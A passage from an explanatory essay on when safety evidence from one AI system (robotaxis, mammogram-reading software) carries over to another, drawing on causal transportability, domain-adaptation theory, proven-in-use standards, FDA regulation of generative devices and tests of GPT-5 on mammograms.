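| Type of road | Driverless crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Share of miles in City A | Share of miles in City B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet streets | 1 | 4 | 70% | 30% |
| Busy main roads | 3 | 5 | 30% | 70% |

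The company has driven only in City A, where its crash rate is

(1 × 0.7) + (3 × 0.3) = 1.6 per million miles.

If its cars do as well on each type of road in City B, their rate there will be

(1 × 0.3) + (3 × 0.7) = 2.4 per million miles.

The comparison with human drivers changes too, even though the software is the same. Human drivers have 4.3 crashes per million miles in City A and 4.7 in City B. The driverless cars have 63% fewer crashes than people in City A but only 49% fewer in City B, so applying the 63% figure to City B would overstate the reduction there.

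Now suppose that a tenth of the driving in City B is on snow, and that it never snows in City A. The dry roads contribute nine-tenths of 2.4, or about 2.2 crashes per million miles. The snowy roads add a tenth of the cars' crash rate on snow, which nobody knows. If that rate is 3, the total is about 2.5. If it is 30, the total is about 5.2. Another billion miles in City A would not show which total is closer to the truth. The formula can correct for situations that are more or less common in the target than in the source, but not for situations that never occurred in the source.

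The formula also fails if z is the wrong thing to measure. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that the researchers recorded people's language skills instead of their age. Language skill does not affect how people respond to the treatment, but it is correlated with age. If New Yorkers are no older and merely learn the language sooner, the result from Los Angeles applies unchanged, and reweighting would make it wrong. If New Yorkers are older, the result needs correcting. The records could look identical in both cases, so the researchers have to know why the cities differ. Speed limits are a similar stand-in for how fast people drive. If drivers in City B ignore the signs, City A's crash rate for streets with a limit of 25 miles an hour will be wrong for City B.

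The weights must also reflect any change the treatment causes in z. Taxi software picks its own routes, so the weights for City B should be based on the roads the taxis would use there, which may differ considerably from those used by the city's traffic overall.

In Pearl and Bareinboim's method, researchers draw a diagram of what causes what and mark each part that might work differently in the target. Leaving a part unmarked assumes that it works the same way in both systems, and researchers have to defend that assumption. If they have to mark everything, the source and the target have no known mechanism in common and none of the evidence carries over. For two systems that share little but the name "AI", it is hard to think of a part that researchers could safely leave unmarked.

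### A limit on errors

Computer scientists meet the same problem whenever they train a program on one set of data and use it on another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the example of a spam filter that has learned from one group of people's email and now has to sort a new user's. They proved an upper limit on the share of the new user's messages that it will get wrong. Apart from a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow, the limit is:

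ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(D_S, D_T) + λ

Here h is the filter, ε_S(h) is its error rate on the original group's email (the source), and ε_T(h) is its error rate on the new user's (the target). D_S and D_T are the two streams of email, and d is the distance between them, which runs from 0 to 2. Roughly speaking, researchers estimate d by training a second program to guess which stream a message came from. The distance is close to 0 if that program does no better than chance, and 2 if it is always right. The last term, λ, is the total error of the best single filter for both streams, meaning its error rate on one plus its error rate on the other.

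Suppose the filter gets 2% of the original email wrong, half the distance is 5% and λ is 3%. The filter will then get at most 10% of the new user's email wrong. But if the original users treat newsletters as junk and the new user wants to read them, no single filter can sort everyone's email correctly, so λ is large and the limit is too high to be useful. One can estimate the distance without knowing which messages are spam, but calculating λ requires correctly sorted email from the new user, so the theorem does not remove the need for evidence from the target.

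A high limit is not evidence that the program will fail. If a computer can tell which of two brands of X-ray machine took a mammogram, the distance between the brands' images would be 2 and the limit on errors would be above 100%, but the screening software might still read images from both perfectly well.

The theorem does not apply when the tasks differ, because it assumes a single program that takes the same kind of input in both places and gives a yes-or-no answer. A mammogram reader can't answer legal questions, so ε_T(h) has no value and there is no limit to calculate. A combined program that both reads mammograms and answers questions would not help. Mammograms are trivial to tell from questions, so the distance would be 2 again, and the program could read every mammogram correctly and still get every question wrong.

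The theory is more encouraging when a little evidence from the target is available. If the new user has sorted a few messages by hand, the best filter learns from both those and the large original collection. The weight given to the sorted messages should depend on how many there are and how much the new user's mail differs from the original collection. Ben-David and colleagues tested this on programs that judge whether a text is positive or negative. A well-chosen weighting did better than using either source alone or weighting every example equally.

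### "Proven in use"

Safety engineers have written rules about when past experience counts as evidence. IEC 61508 is the international safety standard for electronic control systems, and ISO 26262 is the related standard for road vehicles. Both normally require evidence that a part's makers used approved development methods. If that evidence is missing, an engineer can argue instead that the part is "proven in use", meaning that its record shows it is safe enough.

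The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) calls the requirements for a proven-in-use argument "very demanding". Among other things, the user needs records of the hours of use and of every revision to the built-in software, a way to collect data that separates dangerous failures from harmless ones, and evidence that the new application is "clearly comparable". According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), the software and the chip must also be identical to the ones with the good record. For the most safety-critical parts of a car, *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a maximum of one incident in a billion hours.

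*Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) explains the mathematics behind such rules. A software fault is present from the start but has no effect until an unusual combination of events triggers it. If such events are rare, random and independent, failures occur at a steady average rate, and past hours of operation are a good guide to future hours. The rate stays steady only as long as neither the software nor its surroundings change, so Schäbe and Braband say that a component usually becomes a different component once someone has fixed a bug in it. They point out that these conditions are the requirements for a good statistical sample.

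They give two examples of what goes wrong otherwise. Ariane 4, a European rocket, failed only three times in 116 launches, and never because of its guidance software. Engineers reused that software in Ariane 5 and tested it less thoroughly because of its record. On its first flight, in June 1996, Ariane 5 accelerated sideways faster than Ariane 4 ever had. A number became too large for the software to convert, both guidance computers crashed, and the flight failed. Like the snow in City B, the higher acceleration had never occurred in the source.

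The other example is Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. By Schäbe and Braband's rough estimate, it had already given about 50,000 treatments without a reported accident. One of its faults appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds, and operators needed practice before they could type that fast. So the machine became more dangerous as its operators became more skilled, although nobody had changed the software.

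Past safety can also depend on something nobody thought of as a safety measure. Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, describes a hypothetical temperature sensor whose software has run for half a million hours without failing. The air in the plants that use it is normally at about 100°C. Very occasionally something goes wrong and the temperature jumps to 500°C, and the staff then shut down, inspect and restart the plant. A new customer's plant reaches such extremes for a few hours every day. There the sensor's chips, a newer model, send out bursts of error messages, and at the third burst the software runs out of memory and stops.

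The sensor's safety rating allows one dangerous failure in about 11 years, but the sensor fails roughly every two weeks in the new plant. The maker took the sensor's record in the old plants as proof of good software, although shutdowns there had prevented failures by always restarting the software before its memory was full. Ladkin objects that an assessor could have approved the sensor under the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, because the standard required only that the two uses be "sufficiently similar".

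He also calculates that the sensor's maker would need about 300,000 hours of experience without a dangerous failure to support a claim of at most one in 100,000 hours. (Ladkin puts the confidence at 90%, but the formula that RAND used for driverless cars gives 95%.) A limit ten times as strict would require 3 million hours.

The detail in a safety record is as important as its length. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a program that checks a driverless car's plans and intervenes if they look dangerous. It can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger. In their illustration, a log of 50,000 decisions contains two failures of each kind. A cruder log would record four failures without showing which kind they were. They found that such cruder logs can lead to "dangerously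 optimistic" conclusions even when the analyst tries to be cautious. Detailed logs still need interpretation, since a safe outcome after the car brakes does not prove that it had to brake.

### The right test at the wrong moment

A result from one setting may not hold in another, even when the software, the task and the type of patient stay the same. Epic, which makes hospital-records software, sold a tool that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, where random guessing scores 0.5.

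In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent test of the tool at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of only 0.63. The tool missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, yet it raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays. Of 2,552 patients with sepsis, it identified just 183 whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who cite the tool to explain why hospitals adopt AI slowly, trace its lower score to one of its inputs, whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In old records, a prescription is an excellent sign of sepsis because doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect it. But an alert is useful only before the doctor suspects sepsis, when there is no prescription for the tool to use. Other differences, such as how each team defined sepsis, may also have lowered the score.

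Epic's tests were therefore a false precedent for its own product. Test and use would have looked very similar, but the tool made its predictions at a different time, and that was the only difference that mattered. MASAI avoided this problem because its researchers scored each woman's images before anyone had made a diagnosis.

### Five conditions

The requirements from the four fields, together with the Epic case, reduce to five conditions. Evidence about a source supports a claim about a target to the extent that:

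1. people know what produced the result in the source, including the work of staff and the procedures around the system, and the target has those things too;
2. no known difference in the target would be likely to undo the result;
3. the source has been through every kind of situation that matters in the target, even if some were rarer there;
4. the task is the same in both, and so is the outcome that people count;
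5. somebody recorded the failures and the amount of use, under the conditions of real use.

The conditions apply to bad records as well as good ones. A crash caused by a faulty sensor is evidence against other cars with that sensor, but hardly any evidence against cars without it. If a target does not meet the conditions, the source's record leaves open whether the target is dangerous.

No list of conditions is enough on its own. John Norton, a philosopher of science, argues that no general rule separates good analogies from bad ones and that each depends on particular facts about the case. The sensor's maker could have read all five conditions and still not realised what effect the shutdowns were having, but the conditions would at least have given it a reason to ask why the sensor had never failed.

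### From one screening programme to another

Suppose a country short of radiologists wants to copy MASAI, with the same software and the same rule for when a second radiologist reads an exam. The task and the outcomes are the same, and the Swedish researchers carefully recorded failures, including interval cancers. The reason for the good result is also fairly well understood. The software ranked the exams well, and radiologists used the ranking sensibly.

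The trial's result may not hold in the country, whose radiologists, X-ray machines and version of the software may all differ from those in the trial. None of these differences is certain to change the result, and the country can check each of them before it relies on the software.

A screening programme that uses software tested elsewhere can correct for differences between its women and those in the original study. In a German study, the software flagged 1,223 exams, and 102 of them contained cancer, about one in twelve. Suppose another programme screened the same number of women, but they were half as likely to have cancer. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the software would flag about 1,180 exams, and about 51 of them would contain cancer, or one in 23. Radiologists would have to look through about twice as many false alarms for each cancer, even though the software was just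 as accurate. If the women were also younger, sensitivity itself might fall, because younger women tend to have denser breasts, in which cancers are harder to see. To correct for that, the programme would need separate results for different levels of breast density.

MASAI is therefore good evidence that a similar programme could reduce its radiologists' reading workload without finding fewer cancers, but much weaker evidence that the workload would fall by 44% or that detection would rise by 29%.

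### From one robotaxi operator to another

Two robotaxi operators in the same city seem an even closer match. They perform the same task, a crash means the same thing for both, and the newcomer may drive on the same streets where Waymo built its record.

Waymo and its competitors differ in the things that produced Waymo's results, including sensors, software and choice of streets. An engineer trying to show from past use that a part is safe could not use Waymo's record for a competitor's car, because it is a different product. Waymo's record is much better evidence about its own expansion into another city. The car and the company stay the same, so one can correct for the different mix of roads, although that correction no longer works when it snows.

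Some of what we know about Waymo also applies to the competitor. All driverless cars avoid some causes of human crashes, such as drunk driving, though they may crash for new reasons. Waymo has also shown that a driverless taxi service can have a crash rate far below the human one, which nobody knew ten years ago. And if the competitor drives on the same streets at the same hours, it can use Waymo's human benchmark, since that benchmark describes the people who drive there. The competitor would then need to supply only data on its own crashes and miles.

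### What a weak similarity is worth

Someone might object that conditions this strict would make it impossible to learn from experience. No two cities are identical, and companies update their software all the time. Medical researchers test drugs on animals without knowing every difference between animals and people that might matter. Hesse's demand for a causal connection would also have ruled out a famous scientific analogy. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory, such as its colour and its crooked path. Metal points attract the electrical fluid, so he suggested, correctly, that they might attract lightning too, although he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and attraction to metal points.

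The objection would succeed if the only choices were to accept a precedent completely or to ignore it. But evidence can also shift a belief a little, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the claim is that a new robotaxi operator's cars crash less often than human drivers, and the evidence is Waymo's good record. The likelihood ratio is the probability of that record if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the two companies had nothing relevant in common, the two probabilities would be equal and the ratio would be 1. If they had a little in common, the probabilities might be 60% and 40%, which gives a ratio of 1.5. If the claim were instead about Waymo's own cars on similar streets in a neighbouring city, the probabilities might be 95% and 5%, which gives a ratio of 19. These percentages are illustrative.

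| Relation between source and target | Likelihood ratio | Belief that started at 50% | Belief that started at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant in common | 1 | 50% | 10% |
| Weak similarity | 1.5 | 60% | 14% |
| Nearly the same system | 19 | 95% | 68% |

So the weak similarity is of some use. A rise from 50% to 60% might persuade a city to let the newcomer test its cars with a safety driver, but it would be a poor reason to let them drive without one. Franklin likewise concluded "Let the experiment be made" after listing his twelve similarities.

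Direct evidence soon outweighs a weak analogy. Suppose the newcomer's true rate is either 1 crash per million miles or 4, which is about the human rate, and its cars have two crashes in their first 2 million miles. That result is about 25 times as probable at the lower rate, so it would raise a 50% belief in the lower rate to 96%. Adding Waymo's record, with its ratio of 1.5, would raise the belief only to 97%, whereas without the crash data it would have raised it from 50% to 60%.

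People can also misuse the rule by multiplying the ratios of many weak analogies that aren't independent. Ten independent successes with a ratio of 1.5 each would have a combined ratio of about 58, enough to raise a belief from 50% to 98%. But if ten mammogram readers succeed for the same reason, the second success adds little evidence and the tenth adds almost none.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) worked out a more careful version for driverless cars in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*. They ask how well a car's winter driving record in one city supports a claim about its safety there in summer. They consider every set of starting beliefs that fits a few stated assumptions, rather than choosing one, and report the lowest confidence any of them gives. In their example, an assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter, because difficult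 situations make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving.

The assessor wants to show that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 driving situations. After 200 summer situations without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident of this. If the car also handles 1,000 winter situations without a failure, that confidence rises to about 89.9%. The 1,000 winter situations can replace about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less confidence, because however well it goes, the assessor could still be wrong that the car fails no more often in summer than in winter.

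This ratio of about eight to one applies to the same car running the same software on the same streets. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system itself for future work. An assessor would struggle to justify close to 90% confidence that another company's car is no worse than the first, so each mile of the old record would count as even less evidence.

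## How do generative models differ in the respects that matter?

Winter driving is only partial evidence about summer driving, even for the same car with the same software. A mammogram reader and a medical chatbot differ much more, so the performance of one is weaker evidence about the other. Wang and Barocas, writing with Andrew Selbst and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, identify four differences between generative models and older, task-specific AI, which they call predictive. Generative models can do many unrelated jobs, and they are hard to evaluate. They raise legal problems that predictive systems rarely did, such as defamation. Several companies also usually share the work of building one generative product.

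The paper is about regulation, but all four differences also affect whether the record of software that reads mammograms can support a claim about a chatbot. Suppose software at a clinic scores one woman's mammogram, while another woman finds a lump in her breast at home and asks a chatbot whether she needs to see a doctor.

### What produced the good record

One system's record is evidence about a new system only if people know what produced that record and the new system shares it. In the Swedish trial MASAI, the software had learned from images with known answers, and at least one radiologist read every exam. Chatbot developers reward the answers that human raters prefer, and raters may sometimes prefer a reassuring answer to a correct one. A woman using a chatbot at home also has no radiologist to give a second opinion.

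A mistake therefore does harm in a different way. If Transpara, the software in MASAI, scores a cancer too low, a radiologist still reads the image and may catch it. But if a chatbot wrongly tells a woman that her lump is probably a harmless cyst, the harm depends on whether she believes it and puts off seeing a doctor. Suppose a chatbot wrongly reassures 20 women with cancerous lumps. If half of them see a doctor anyway, ten delay. But if another 15 women with cancerous lumps misread sound advice as an all-clear, 25 delay in total. A test that counts only wrong answers would not measure how many women delay.

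Radiologists also follow bad suggestions, as the research on automation bias found, but they can check them against their training and an image, and patients often have neither. In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the paper suggests that devices for patients may need tighter controls than devices for clinicians, because people without medical expertise are less likely to notice errors.

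### Differences that could undo it

Nobody has much to gain from fooling a mammogram reader, whereas some people deliberately try to get harmful answers out of chatbots.

Chatbots also change more often, and sometimes without their operator's consent. When Transpara's maker released a new version, researchers could compare it with the old one on past exams. A hospital that builds a chatbot on another company's model may find that the company has changed the model. A paper that the FDA prepared for an advisory committee describes such models as "intended to change rapidly over time" and notes that they may not be medical devices themselves. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* says that the FDA now asks separately about these updates, because the model's vendor may trigger them rather than the device's maker.

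The developer of a predictive system usually knows how the customer will use it, and the two often build it together. With generative AI, one company may train the base model, a second adapt it to medicine and a third put it into an app. Wang and Barocas argue that this makes it hard to decide who is responsible when something goes wrong. Under product liability law, the supplier of a component is generally liable if the component itself is defective. But once another company has adapted a model, nobody can take the product apart to check whether the defect was in the base model.

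A base model's good record does not apply to the products that other companies make from it. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) explains that further training changes the numbers inside a model that determine its behaviour, so any earlier validation becomes obsolete. Someone has to test the finished system again.

### Situations that nobody tested

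Wang and Barocas explain why chatbots are hard to evaluate by describing what makes predictive systems easier to evaluate. A predictive system has a set task, so tests of it are targeted, well scoped, and reproducible. They are targeted because the tester measures how well the system does that one task, and well scoped because the tester knows what kind of input the system will receive. They are reproducible because another tester with the same inputs and the same measure should get the same result.

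Scope matters because a record supports a new use only if it includes the situations that arise in that use. Transpara receives only mammograms. The woman with the lump might be 25 or 75, or pregnant, or writing in her second language, and she might not mention until her sixth message that her mother died of breast cancer. Ten yes-or-no details like these produce 1,024 versions of one question, and twenty produce more than a million. The FDA accepts in its discussion paper that "it may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input", as Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) reports.

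The MASAI trial did not have to test every conceivable mammogram to be informative, because the women whom the programme screens next year will be much like those in the trial. A chatbot's developer could also test it on a random sample of real conversations, which would be far better than inventing questions. But people keep finding new uses for a chatbot, so the sample may not resemble later conversations. It would also contain few conversations in which a mistake could kill someone.

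### Questions without one right answer

When screening software flags a woman, a biopsy can show whether she has cancer, so a developer can check the software's scores against the truth. A generative model might be asked questions such as "Should I worry about this lump?", which have no single correct reply. Two good doctors would word their answers differently, and an accurate answer can still fail if it frightens the woman so much that she stops reading.

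Evaluators tend to test a model's general abilities, often with multiple-choice questions. Wang and Barocas call the link between such scores and performance on real tasks "often quite tenuous". The FDA is considering an approach closer to how doctors qualify, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). Digital Health Insights reports that a device would first take the equivalent of a board exam on its knowledge, analysis, safety behaviour, communication and ability to cope with different populations. It would then have to perform well in realistic use, perhaps by running alongside clinicians without affecting care. The standard might be the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of the median clinician. This is a proposal for comment, and Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) notes that it leaves open how to set a pass mark when the device's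 answers vary.

The comparison with doctors also raises a fair objection to much of this section. A doctor is general-purpose too, no medical exam covers every patient, and two visits to the same doctor may produce different advice, yet society licenses doctors. But a person's exam result is informative because long experience has shown what else people who pass can do. The tasks that are hard for software may differ from those that are hard for people, as Dreyfuss and Raux found with an old version of ChatGPT, so passing a hard exam may be weaker evidence of ability for software than for a person. The realistic trial is therefore the more important half of the FDA's idea.

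A chatbot can also cause harms that a mammogram score can't and that screening trials don't measure. It could reproduce a copyrighted textbook or libel a named surgeon by inventing a malpractice case. MASAI's results have no bearing on copyright, defamation, fraud or weapons information, which, Wang and Barocas note, each come under different laws and need different experts.

### Repeating the test and recording failures

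A mammogram classifier normally gives the same image the same score every time. A chatbot usually chooses its words partly at random, so one good answer is weak evidence about the next. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice 1% of the time in reply to a particular question. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous reply, a tester must ask the question *n* times, where

0.99^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.

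That is for one wording of one question. Developers can reduce the randomness, but the answer also depends on the hidden instructions that each app adds, so two products built on the same model may behave differently.

A chatbot company can keep a complete record of what its software told people, which few clinics have for their doctors. But the company usually never learns whether a user's lump was cancer, whereas the MASAI researchers could find out which women were later diagnosed with cancer. MedTech Dive reports that generative devices also make it harder to define the limits of their intended use and to notice when performance declines.

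### Driverless cars with language models inside

Narrow and generative AI may be harder to tell apart than the comparison has so far assumed. Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, writes that the distinction between narrow and general models now looks "quaint", and the best-known narrow system in this debate supports his view.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system with three main components. The first combines camera, lidar and radar data and reacts quickly. The second is a vision-language model, which interprets images and can reason about them in words. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. The third uses the output of the other two to predict what other road users will do and propose a path for the car. These models are too large to run in a vehicle, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them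 and installs those.

Waymo also limits what the language model can do. According to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), such models are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness, so they only supply "hints" about the scene. A separate layer of software, itself partly AI, checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and can reject it.

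Waymo's crash record is now partly a safety record for generative AI. Carchidi reports Missy Cummings's view that generative AI is unsuitable for any safety-critical system. Waymo's cars are evidence against that view, though its crash figures do not show how many of the miles involved generative components. But the record reflects the whole system, including lidar, maps, checking software and remote staff. A car's planned path is also much easier to check than a chatbot's answer. Software can calculate whether a path would take a car through a red light, but there is no comparably simple way to calculate whether advice about a lump is sound.

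In 2024, Waymo researchers tried giving a general model a larger role. Their experimental model, EMMA, used Gemini to go directly from sensor data to a planned path (Waymo, 2024). Two years later, Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai said that systems built purely in this way were "not able to meet our safety bar" at the company's scale. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* reports the remark and notes that Waymo has a commercial reason to make it. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are building such systems, and may yet succeed with better models.

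Letting passengers instruct a car in their own words would create new dangers, so even a car with an excellent record would need a new safety argument if its maker allowed this. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) studies vision-language-action models, which take in images and language and control a vehicle. If a passenger told such a car to reverse, it might obey without checking for pedestrians. The researchers listed nine situations, such as changing lanes or crossing an intersection, and worked out which instructions would be dangerous in each. They used the list to build a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Their safety case has to show that the car refuses dangerous instructions and follows safe ones. Their example, SimLingo, drives only in a simulator, so the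 paper shows what such an argument would need to contain but offers no evidence about real roads.

### What American regulators have cleared

Medical imaging is changing in a similar way. Some companies now start from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (2026) counted 14 FDA-cleared devices with some link to foundation models by May 2026, but only two of the official summaries use the term. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get clearance, inferred eight of the others from press releases, research papers and similar clues. Innolitics itself says that one of the eight, Paige Prostate, runs on an older design, so 14 is probably too high for devices that contain such a model. Innolitics also thinks the shift goes further than official records suggest. Makers have a reason to describe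 new models in familiar terms, because they bring most devices to market by showing substantial equivalence to an existing one.

The table lists six recent products that contain a broad model, by their makers' account, or that generate text.

| Product | What it produces | Status with the FDA |
|---|---|---|
| DeepHealth Chest XRay | Marks on the image for four categories of finding | Cleared, announced September 2026 |
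| a2z-Unified-Triage | Alerts for seven urgent findings on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis | Cleared November 2025 |
| Aidoc CT triage | Alerts for 14 findings | Cleared January 2026 |
| UpDoc | Conversation about an insulin plan that a clinician has set | Cleared December 2025 |
| Aidoc chest X-ray reporting | Draft reports covering more than 100 findings | Breakthrough designation, June 2026 |
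| Harrison.ai reporting | Draft radiology reports | Breakthrough designation, November 2026 |

The cleared imaging products all have short, fixed lists of outputs. DeepHealth trained its model on large numbers of chest X-rays, but the product may mark only four kinds of abnormality, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). Innolitics' *Analysis of K252366 a2z-Unified-Triage* (2025) calls this approach "constrained shell, generalist core." The two products that write reports, from Aidoc and Harrison.ai, are closer to a chatbot, but they have FDA breakthrough designation rather than clearance. Designation gives a company more contact with the FDA and faster review, but no permission to sell, according to Reuter's *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (2026) and *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*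 (2026).

UpDoc talks to patients, but the FDA's decision summary explains that a clinician sets the treatment plan, including instructions for adjusting the insulin, and that separate parts of the software hold the conversation and provide the clinical service. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) reports that the language model handles the conversation and the clinician's rules determine the dose. UpDoc's maker calls it the first cleared device of its kind to use language models with patients, but did not announce the December clearance until June. The late announcement may explain why the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, which counts about 1,450 authorised AI devices, says that none appears to be generative.

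FDA clearance is modest evidence of safety. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that researchers had tested only 3 of 1,357 cleared AI devices for their effect on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions.

A broad model also needs evidence for each thing it does. Aidoc reported an average sensitivity of 97% and an average specificity of 98% for the 11 findings that the FDA newly cleared in January, according to The Jerusalem Post. If the software checked a healthy patient for all 11 conditions, with a 2% chance of a false alarm on each, and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

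1 − 0.98^11 ≈ 20%.

The errors may well overlap, which would lower the figure. But a system that looks for more things has more chances to be wrong, and it can do badly on one condition even when its average is good.

### Why the task matters more than the architecture

A hospital can use the same test for two very different designs if they do the same job. Qure.ai replaced a central part of its chest X-ray software with a newer type of network, and a hospital could still compare the old and new versions on the same X-rays. But a single foundation model might power both a tool that marks lung nodules and a chatbot that explains scans to patients. A hospital that tested the nodule tool would learn almost nothing about whether patients understand the chatbot.

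Wang and Barocas also recommend that regulators base rules on how people use a model. They illustrate the problem with regulating a technique instead by citing European rules on genetically modified crops. The rules covered plants altered with one technique, recombinant DNA. Some seed producers switched to inducing random mutations with chemicals or radiation, which the rules did not cover although the risks may be just as great. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from a think tank much warier of regulation, also favours rules for specific applications. Wang and Barocas allow an exception for severe and irreversible harms, such as help with biological weapons, because it could be too late to act by the time regulators see how people use a model.

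Architecture still matters to some extent. A language model that does one narrow job can still give varying answers, and its vendor can change it. A narrow purpose helps only if something enforces it. A mammogram-reading system can't receive a question about chest pain, and nobody can hail a Waymo in a town the company doesn't serve. But a chatbot whose terms of use rule out medical advice will still get medical questions, and people may act on its answers.

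### Does generality help with rare cases?

Supporters of broad models reasonably counter that generality can make a system safer. A narrow system learns from examples, and the most dangerous situations are often too rare to provide many. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead. If the lane beside it is clear, a system that looks only for free space might drive past. A model with general knowledge can recognise the fire and prompt the car to turn around. Waymo also says that such models help its cars interpret a police officer's hand signals at the scene of a collision.

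The argument applies to medicine too. A woman can tell a chatbot, but not mammogram-reading software, that her breast has become red and swollen, which can be a sign of a rare, aggressive cancer that often forms no lump.

These examples are plausible, but they show only that general knowledge could help. Neither of Waymo's accounts compares crash rates with and without the language model, so neither measures the benefit. General knowledge also did not prevent Waymo's cars from overwhelming the remote staff with requests during the San Francisco power cut.

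A broad system helps overall only if it prevents more failures in rare cases than it adds in ordinary ones. Suppose one trip in 10,000 involves a rare danger. Of the 100 such dangers in a million trips, a narrow system mishandles 50 and a broad one mishandles 10, so the broad system prevents 40 failures. But if it also makes one extra mistake in every 10,000 ordinary trips, it adds about 100 failures. To reduce total failures, it would have to make fewer than one extra mistake in about 25,000 ordinary trips. These numbers are invented, but they show why a company might restrict a language model to giving hints and let other software handle the rest. Most chatbots don't divide the work this way, and the same broad model answers both common and rare questions.

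## What happens when generative models are tested directly?

The simplest way to compare a chatbot with mammogram-reading software is to test the chatbot on mammograms. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Is ChatGPT-5 Ready for Mammogram VQA?*, within days of OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025. They took images from four public collections and turned the known facts about each image into multiple-choice questions, such as whether a finding looked cancerous. For each question, GPT-5 received a single image, wrote out its reasoning and then picked an answer, with no extra training for the task.

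On one of the four collections, GPT-5 flagged 63.5% of the cancers and cleared 52.3% of the images without cancer, which means it wrongly flagged the other 47.7%. Flagging images at random at that rate would have caught 47.7% of the cancers, so GPT-5 did only a little better than chance.

To see what such figures would mean in a clinic, suppose that 8 of every 1,000 women screened have cancer, which is about the rate in the Swedish trial MASAI. The number of false alarms among the other 992 would be

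992 × (1 − 0.523) ≈ 473 with GPT-5, and

992 × (1 − 0.985) ≈ 15 at the specificity that MASAI achieved.

GPT-5 would also find only about 5 of the 8 cancers. Roughly 1 in 95 of the women it flagged would have cancer, compared with about 3 in 10 in MASAI.

This calculation probably underestimates GPT-5, because the test differed from ordinary screening. The images were scans of old film mammograms, and they included benign lesions, which are harder to tell from cancer than a normal breast is. The researchers also balanced the sample so that each answer was correct equally often. GPT-5 had one image, while a radiologist normally has four images of each woman and often her earlier mammograms. The radiologists and GPT-5 also read different images, since Li and colleagues took the human figures, 86.9% sensitivity and 88.9% specificity, from earlier publications, including national benchmarks for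 American screening.

Specialised software gives a closer comparison. On the same collection, GPT-5 correctly classified 58.2% of the images as cancerous or not, and the best specialised system scored 82.0%. On the other three collections, GPT-5 scored between 35.0% and 55.0%, and the best specialised systems between 79.7% and 90.6%. Florea, Wang and colleagues, from the same research group, repeated these scores in a wider review in March 2026, *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner*. They put GPT-5 at 52 to 64% on mammography and specialised systems at over 80%, but warn that the specialised systems were trained and tested under different procedures, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

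Some of GPT-5's correct answers may also have been lucky. Li and colleagues include one case in which it correctly identified a cancer, but its written reasoning described normal tissue with no specific signs of cancer.

### Newer models on mammograms

Two 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2, the successor to GPT-5. One, *Clinical Performance Tradeoffs of ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking (OpenAI) Compared with Radiologist Interpretation* (Alarifi, Aloufi and colleagues, 2026), used mammograms from 100 Saudi patients referred for a biopsy, 61 of whom had cancer. ChatGPT flagged 58 of the cancers, a sensitivity of 95.1%, while the radiologists' original reports had flagged 50. Higher sensitivity alone does not show that ChatGPT performed better overall.

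But ChatGPT also flagged 35 of the 39 patients without cancer, a specificity of 10.3%, compared with 56.4% for the radiologists. Of the 93 patients it flagged, 62% had cancer, compared with 61% of all 100 patients, so a doctor would have learned almost nothing from a positive result. Negative results were not very useful either, because 3 of the 7 patients it cleared had cancer. It named the correct breast in 37 of the 61 patients with cancer, while guessing would have been right in about 30.

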